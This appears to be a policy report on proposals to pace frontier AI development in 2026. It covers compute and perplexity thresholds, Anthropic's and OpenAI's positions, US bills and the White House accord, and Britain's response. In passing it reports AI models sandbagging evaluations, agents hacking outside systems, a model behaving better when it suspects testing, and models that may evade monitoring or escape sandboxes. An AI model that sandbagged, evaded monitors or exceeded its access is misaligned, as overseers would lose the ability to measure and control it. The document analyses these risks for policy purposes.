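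This measure is appealing because a company can calculate it before training starts. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. An inspector with access to the data centre's records could do the same calculation, but outsiders without access have to trust the company. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the compute that companies report.

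A bigger problem is that better algorithms let companies do more with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to drop to 10²⁵ after about 15 months to keep stopping models of the same ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold, which would change the 15 months to about two years or about seven months. Nobody can set a reliable schedule for lowering the limit with estimates that far apart.

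The limit of 10²⁶ training operations is already too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train, so the limit would not have changed how Anthropic trained them. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even with no restraint on its research. Since June, Anthropic has wanted the threshold for large developers lowered to 10²⁵.

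A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason longer or make many attempts at a problem. In Ansari's illustration, a system that does this might need only 10²⁴ training operations to match one that took 10²⁶. Researchers who want hard ceilings disagree widely about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals for international agreements, with ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

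These objections apply to limits on a single training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs also use it to run experiments and produce data. A cap on all the computing power a company uses to improve its models, as Larsen and Dean propose, would therefore be harder to get around, though algorithmic progress would weaken it too.

### Benchmark scores

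A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a score. It measures ability more directly than compute does, and anyone with access to a model can usually run a public one. But benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

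Ho and colleagues get around this by combining about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit these numbers to the published results with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, models two, four and six units above the difficulty score 88%, 98% and 99.8%. Each of these four models is two units more capable than the one before, but this benchmark barely distinguishes the last two, so the scale has to rely on harder benchmarks.

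Epoch AI, where several of these researchers work, keeps the scale updated as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index could be very useful for pacing, because in simulations the method reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But it reduces many different abilities to one number, and a company can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it better at much else.

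Under a capability ceiling, a company would be tempted to make its model look weak. It could test the model with poor instructions or too little time to think. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Independent testing would catch some of this, but good tests for the most capable models are becoming scarce. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

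### Perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, and perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, since −ln(1/4) is about 1.386 and exp(1.386) is 4. If it gives each one 1/2, its perplexity is 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the average negative log probability, before taking the exponential, and call it log-perplexity or loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with a short example sentence.

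On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on them. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. All the figures come from the same kind of text, taken from OpenAI's own codebase and kept out of training.

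| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.73 | 2.08 |

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and that it expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. That range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the faster rate continued, OpenAI would get from its November model to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

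This is some of the best public evidence for Amodei's claim that AI has sped up, though it puts the speed-up a few months before the summer. The Epoch index has not accelerated nearly as much, so this doesn't mean that models are gaining ability seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little held-out text to test on. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

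The tokeniser matters because perplexity is an average per token. Suppose two models each give a passage a total probability of 1/256, so they predict it equally well. If one splits the passage into four tokens, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into eight, its perplexity is 2. The text matters too, since repetitive code is much easier to predict than a novel. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's own code, lower than the 0.73 of OpenAI's newest model, but nobody thinks Claude was the better model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

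Labs could solve most of this by testing every model on the same text and averaging the prediction error over characters instead of tokens. An outside evaluator would have to keep the text secret, because a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well.

Deciding which score is dangerous is harder. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A lab might have to build a model that scores 0.70 to learn what it can do.

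### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. Researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength before reinforcement learning begins. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, which uses mostly internal benchmarks, and with the public estimates of Ho and colleagues, which are on a different scale.

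| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index | Public estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. The public estimates put the four models in the same order as Anthropic's index, so this objection doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic's tests.

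Second, a lab could make its loss look worse with little effect on sales, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. For instance, it might change how it finishes pretraining in a way that raises the loss but makes little difference after reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that a lab could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or by lying, which auditors could detect more easily. This argument is convincing for released models but less so for models that a company keeps to itself, because no customer would notice if the company tested them badly.

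Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and intensive training can amplify the effects of a badly designed reward in any of them. He has in mind behaviour like the July agents' obsession with how OpenAI would score them. He also reports that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining did better on an automated test for misaligned behaviour. Scores ranged from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest, where lower is better. He admits that this evidence is weak. The strongest model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

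A good argument on the other side is OpenAI's finding that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This makes perplexity particularly relevant to OpenAI's first threshold, which concerns monitoring. Kaplan accepts the finding but replies that the monitoring models can improve too. Stronger pretraining may make misbehaviour harder to see, while more reinforcement learning may make it more common, and the published evidence doesn't show which is worse.

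Kaplan therefore proposes to keep using loss as an early warning and to combine it with an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators would test unreleased models, and Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI. He doesn't say what levels of these measures should make a company stop.

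### The speed-up from AI

The last of Kaplan's measures is the closest to what worries Amodei, because it tracks the self-improvement loop. It is also the hardest to calculate, because it requires estimating how fast the same researchers would have progressed without AI, and no lab runs an experiment to measure that.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests a more observable figure, the share of AI research that AI performs. It also suggests measuring how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The share can be misleading, though. Suppose a project takes four weeks of coding and six weeks of running experiments. If AI does all the coding instantly, the project still takes six weeks, so AI writes 100% of the code but makes the work only about 1.7 times as fast.

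A company could also lower the share on paper by having employees approve the AI's decisions without really reading them. Only people inside the company could notice this, and even they may disagree about whether it was happening. METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

### A ceiling or a speed limit?

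OpenAI's ceiling and Anthropic's waiting period would prevent different accidents. Suppose the best model scores 180 on some index, scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and the ceiling is 200. With only a ceiling, a lab whose AI suddenly became much better at research could reach 199 in a month without breaking any rule. A speed limit of 5 points a year would prevent that jump, but on its own it would only delay the lab from reaching 200 in two years to reaching it in four, and the lab would then continue past 200 even if nobody could monitor such a model.

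A ceiling also gives labs a strong reason to do safety work, because better safeguards let them move to higher capability levels, whereas a speed limit's wait ends whether or not anyone has used it well. But a speed limit gives people some extra time wherever the danger is, while a ceiling is useless if it is set in the wrong place. A speed limit also needs less measurement, although someone still has to decide which models are new enough for it to apply.

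A capability ceiling and a speed limit would work better together. Labs waiting at a ceiling would keep improving their algorithms, so they might jump straight to the next ceiling when the first was raised. A speed limit would slow that jump. The law Amodei proposed in November includes both.

Either rule would have to cover models that companies use only internally. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the public learned of it only because Kaplan published the chart.

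## How the US government responded

When Amodei published his essay, members of Congress had already introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

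The Trump administration was relying on developers' cooperation. In early June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

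The administration's first reactions to the essay were hostile. Trump made his "sick conspiracy" remark two days after it appeared, and the FTC's chairman said a day later that he was suspicious of the companies' motives.

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, was much more receptive. On 13 September, he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He wanted the law to require them at every company and to ensure that companies "properly and safely pace new developments". But he warned against using regulation to lock in monopolies, bypass state laws or grant broad exemptions, and against ceding ground to China.

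Three days later, a coalition of advocacy groups, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, sent a letter to the Senate's leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published it. The groups did not ask for a slowdown, but they wanted the government to set binding safety standards, require independent audits and leave states free to add stricter rules. They thought voluntary promises would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

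### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt the name the same day.

The executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to have four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

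1. **Internal controls:** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team:** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator:** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
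4. **Board oversight:** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and does not place companies under a government supervisor of the kind banks have. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A Newsweek commentary, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), said morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks the accord. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

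A "morally binding" promise can still carry legal risk. In November, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls, but obvious if it had promised to hire an auditor and never did.

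The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Self-policing can fail in this way because an internal team doesn't help much if executives can ignore it. The fourth layer addresses this by sending reports to directors as well, but the directors must be willing to overrule the executives.

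### What Amodei got from it

The accord overlaps with Amodei's three steps mainly on outside scrutiny and common standards.

| What Amodei asked for in September | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Evaluators who verify commitments, report incidents and assess alignment, including during training | An assessment of whether the company's controls work, which goes to a board committee |
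| Common safety standards among companies in democracies | Regular meetings of the signers to establish standards and best practices |
| Limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress" | Nothing |
| Government support for coordination | The president's backing, and a suggestion that laws or regulations may eventually make sense |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing |

None of the four layers requires a company to slow down. A company that took the accord seriously might delay a model to fix a fault, but it could also keep training during the repair, whereas pacing, as Amodei defines it, would make it wait.

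This omission probably explains why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign, since both oppose an industry-wide slowdown. The accord is still an improvement, even if audits are only occasional, because only Anthropic and OpenAI had previously promised to admit outside evaluators. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia have now accepted some form of outside assessment too. Promising to meet regularly also took some confidence, because four of the six companies had been sued eleven days earlier for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

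Amodei called the accord "a start". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), he said that if the companies worked with the president, "we can win safely". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to consider the matter largely settled, writing on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

The best argument for Sacks's view is that six American companies could sign the accord without waiting for Congress or an international agreement, which might take years. That is a good reason to adopt the four layers immediately, but it doesn't show that they are enough. Companies can start policing themselves while governments negotiate something stronger.

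By early December, the White House's SI Force had given frontier AI developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). "SI" stands for Trump's new name for AI.

### Approval under an unpublished framework

The administration exercised more control over AI than the accord suggests. By mid-October it was operating what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models, even though the June order had reportedly ruled out compulsory licensing. It had not published the framework, and outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

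A government with such a system can delay a release without a policy on pacing. But if the rules are secret, companies can't easily prepare for them, and outsiders can't tell which standard a delayed model failed to meet or whether it was delayed for safety reasons.

Two senators, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds, publicly urged the administration to go further by adopting mandatory safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape their sandboxes (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Earlier in October, Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To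 Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

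The July break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it fell well short of that standard. To block OpenAI's next model, the government would have had to show that something far worse was imminent. The botnet in Amodei's forecast would easily do enough damage, but a judge might reasonably doubt that a danger 6–12 months away is imminent.

To block a model under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

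Safety advocates also criticized the bill's rules for evaluators. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. But they could certify themselves, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on tying payment to results wouldn't prevent this, because a lab could hire a different evaluator the next time.

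The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could update the rules, which is a serious weakness in a law about a technology that changes every few months. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research than the original FRONTIER Act, the main bill then before Congress.

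Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. Hashim describes the company as the target of a capricious executive branch, and Mills reports that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. An official who could stop any model at will could also punish a company for its politics. But a law could let the department stop a model for a few weeks and require a court's approval for anything longer. That would protect companies from most abuse while keeping a dangerous model out of use until the court ruled.

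### Anthropic's position on state law

The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Laws on other subjects, such as child safety, would have stayed in force. The original FRONTIER Act had similar provisions, but Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

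Anthropic first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Six weeks later, Amodei took a very different position. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states "should be free to go further in most areas". He also wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

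Imprecise wording seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a bill that displaces three states' frontier laws and bars every state from suspending a dangerous model is mostly a ceiling. Either Anthropic changed its position or its draft had not reflected Amodei's. In 2025 he publicly fought an attempt to block state AI laws without any federal regulation in their place, but he could have done so and still accepted the trade in the October draft. His words "primarily" and "most" still leave Anthropic room to support overriding some state laws.

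Congress was also moving away from overriding state AI laws. A June discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By early December, none of the three main frontier AI bills would override stronger state laws.

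### Three bills in early December

Obernolte and Trahan's draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which they and other members introduced on 23 July. It would have set uniform national rules requiring audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depended on a developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, but the two are still talking.

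The other two bills are newer. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of their draft text on 2 December. Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

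| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could it delay a model?** | Yes, if the government judged the model dangerous | Yes; advanced models would need approval before release | Yes; models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |
| **Could it limit the growth of capabilities?** | Not directly | Not directly | Yes |
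| **Who would examine the models?** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company could find it hard to predict when the government would block a model. Under the MONITOR Act's licences, the government would decide whether to allow each release, but a company waiting for approval might still use the model to develop its successor. The SAFE AI Act deals with this better, because evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release.

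It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. For example, it might cap how much a company's models could improve in a year or how much computing power the company used for research. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it effectively ban fully automated AI research.

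CAISI would not have to use these powers. It would still have to choose a measure of capability and a number, and every candidate has serious flaws.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would strengthen the incentive Zuckerberg relies on when he argues that each lab can set its own pace. The draft may go further than Amodei wants, since he would hold companies responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care. Companies would also face civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

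The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028. If METR's four-month doubling time for task length holds, models could by then handle tasks about 23 times as long as in January 2027. The period in Amodei's forecast begins in March 2027, but the government would have almost nothing besides the emergency power until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues give no starting dates for the other two bills.

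Any of the three main bills would have to pass very quickly to become law in this Congress, because bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January and have to be introduced again. Two days before Amodei's essay, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. In December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with support from both parties, and it had one Republican backer. Democrats will control Congress from January, but to enact a bill they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

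## The British reaction and the King's meeting with AI leaders

On 17 September, five days after Amodei published his essay, King Charles III met about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, Scotland, to discuss how AI should develop. He had planned the meeting before the essay appeared, though the timing made it look like a response to the call for a slowdown.

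*King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Politico had already revealed the plans for the King's meeting by 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. One of Politico's anonymous sources named Jensen Huang, Demis Hassabis and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, as guests. The Ditchley Foundation, an independent body that hosts private discussions of international questions, ran the event with the King's Trust, the King's Foundation and the Sustainable Markets Initiative, according to Stanciuc's *King Charles to tell AI leaders to keep the technology in the* (2026). Charles had been interested in AI for years. He addressed Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and later gave Huang a copy of his speech. So the meeting happened to coincide with Amodei's call, although the call gave the guests something much more urgent to argue about.

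A British monarch can bring together people who would turn down most other invitations and speak to them in general terms, but can't make policy, lobby for it or take sides on a contested political question. The King therefore had no power to slow frontier AI development.

### Who came and what the King told them

The attendees included Huang of Nvidia and Hassabis, the founder and chairman of Google DeepMind. Amodei and Altman did not attend. OpenAI sent its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic also sent a representative. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, represented the government.

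Their absence left the meeting without the two chief executives who had argued most openly for slowing down. After the King's opening speech, Huang repeated his view that each company is responsible for deploying AI safely and that a coordinated pause is not the answer (Gioino, 2026, *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players*).

A royal official had told Politico that the King would not offer his own views but wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate". His speech, which the Palace published in full, went somewhat further. He called both the "substance" and the "pace" of AI development "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". He said AI was already helping to save lives in medicine, but its creators were increasingly warning that it might develop "darker capacities" and perhaps even take life. He thought it urgent to consider the "existential dangers"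 of the technology falling into the wrong hands. O'Sullivan (2026), in *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence*, quotes his conclusion: "Surely, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?"

The King asked his guests to consider which "fundamental principles" should guide AI development. He also wanted them to discuss how to obtain its benefits "with safety at its heart" and how to build international agreement on doing so.

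The King was worried about the pace of AI, but he asked for control, not a slowdown. The danger he described in most detail was misuse, which is only part of what worries Amodei. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved no misuse. A company can reduce misuse by restricting who may use a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and still train the next model at full speed. Misalignment is a better reason to slow down, because the developer doesn't yet know how to make its own system behave as intended.

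*We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that the executives made no public commitments that day. Friar called for joint work on safety. Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was a few years away.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The meeting led to ten principles, named after the house, which the Ditchley Foundation published on 4 December after further confidential talks. The King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the contributors, who included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also attended.

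The principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress that must serve people and the environment. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, people should remain accountable where the stakes are highest, and society should share the benefits and burdens fairly. Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that the principles also include a warning against unaccountable power over the technology and cover work and education.

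The point closest to pacing is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Nobody at the reception would have disagreed, including Huang, who has always said that a company should stop if its product isn't safe. The disagreement is over how much prudence the situation now requires and whether companies should exercise it together.

George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now runs OpenAI's work with governments, came closer to Amodei's position when he welcomed the principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI developers had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". The phrase sums up pacing well, but it is Osborne's comment and not one of the principles.

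The foundation wanted to offer values and limits against which people could judge their choices, rather than prescribe a system of regulation. Hassabis praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about how people want to live, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed the principles but emphasised that applying them would require engineers to establish who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, test and monitor the system as it changes, and be able to intervene when something goes wrong.

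Lazar's list would have been more useful in July than the principles. OpenAI never denied responsibility for its agents, but it was slow to notice what they were doing. The White House accord is also voluntary, but it at least calls for an outside auditor, so the Dumfries House Principles are even less demanding. They give no one a reason to delay a model, though they may still help people from rival companies and governments talk to one another.

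### A government that wanted AI companies to come

Unlike the King, ministers and Parliament can regulate AI, but the government had been putting off a law on frontier AI for two years before Amodei's essay. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The bill would have required companies to hand over large models for testing by the AI Security Institute.

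The bill was missing again in May 2026, when the King read out the laws his ministers planned to pass. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, points out that the programme covered cybersecurity, digital identity and facial recognition, among other things, but contained no separate AI bill. In September, the King asked the industry for means of control.

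On 8 June, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a conference on AI adoption that the government was "determined to win for Britain on AI". Kendall (2026), *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, describes AI as an engine of both economic and military power. She included "dealing with the risks" as part of winning, but the language of winning is hard to combine with a request that everyone slow down.

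Britain also had a lot of American investment at stake. President Trump's state visit in September 2025 brought a technology agreement between the two countries and a series of investment announcements, though the agreement was later suspended over trade disputes. A government hoping to revive such a deal has a reason not to be the first to restrict the companies involved.

A better argument for caution, unrelated to money, is that Britain would do little to slow global AI development by acting alone. Most frontier models come from American companies. A British limit on how fast companies could improve their models would mainly affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and Google could move the work elsewhere. Britain would then lose jobs and expertise. A company that slows down alone faces the same problem.

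The argument is much weaker against compulsory testing. A company is unlikely to abandon a large market because it has to let a competent public body examine its models, especially if it already does so voluntarily. Britain could have contributed usefully to this part of Amodei's plan without any foreign government's consent.

Another difficulty is that Britain's AI policymakers and the labs draw on the same people. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's plan for exploiting AI, stepped down as chair of ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, on 7 September after taking a job at Anthropic. The Next Web notes that this left Narayan, who had become the first AI minister of cabinet rank in July, to explain how the government had cleared the move. A government that wants other countries to trust it as a neutral examiner of AI companies should take such moves seriously, though Clifford's job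 doesn't show that Anthropic has improper influence over British policy.

### Parliament presses for more

In December 2025, before the slowdown debate, more than 100 members of the two Houses of Parliament backed a campaign by the group ControlAI for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In response to concerns about investment, they mainly argued that voluntary promises are not enough when the possible harm is so large.

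By November 2026, Parliament was discussing the self-improvement loop. Labour MP Liam Byrne and his committee had recently published a report on AI safety. On 30 November, he questioned Burnham at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of House of Commons committees examine the prime minister. Byrne asked about AI systems "advancing faster than our ability to keep them safe", which is almost exactly Amodei's complaint. He also worried that some companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop".

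Burnham said he wanted the day to be "the start of a new conversation about AI". He then read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of it. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". But it said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement.

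The institute was therefore more cautious than Byrne, who said companies were already beginning to remove people from the loop. Its letter still gives important support to Amodei's claim of acceleration, because the institute is a public body with no models to sell. But its evidence may come partly from the same companies, so the support would be stronger if the institute had measured the acceleration independently.

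The institute also told Burnham that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This warning fits the institute's findings that newer models are harder to monitor. Burnham also told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

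### Burnham's line in the sand

Burnham responded that countries should agree on one principle, that people must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office called on nations to unite urgently behind it in its announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to reach a deal that year.

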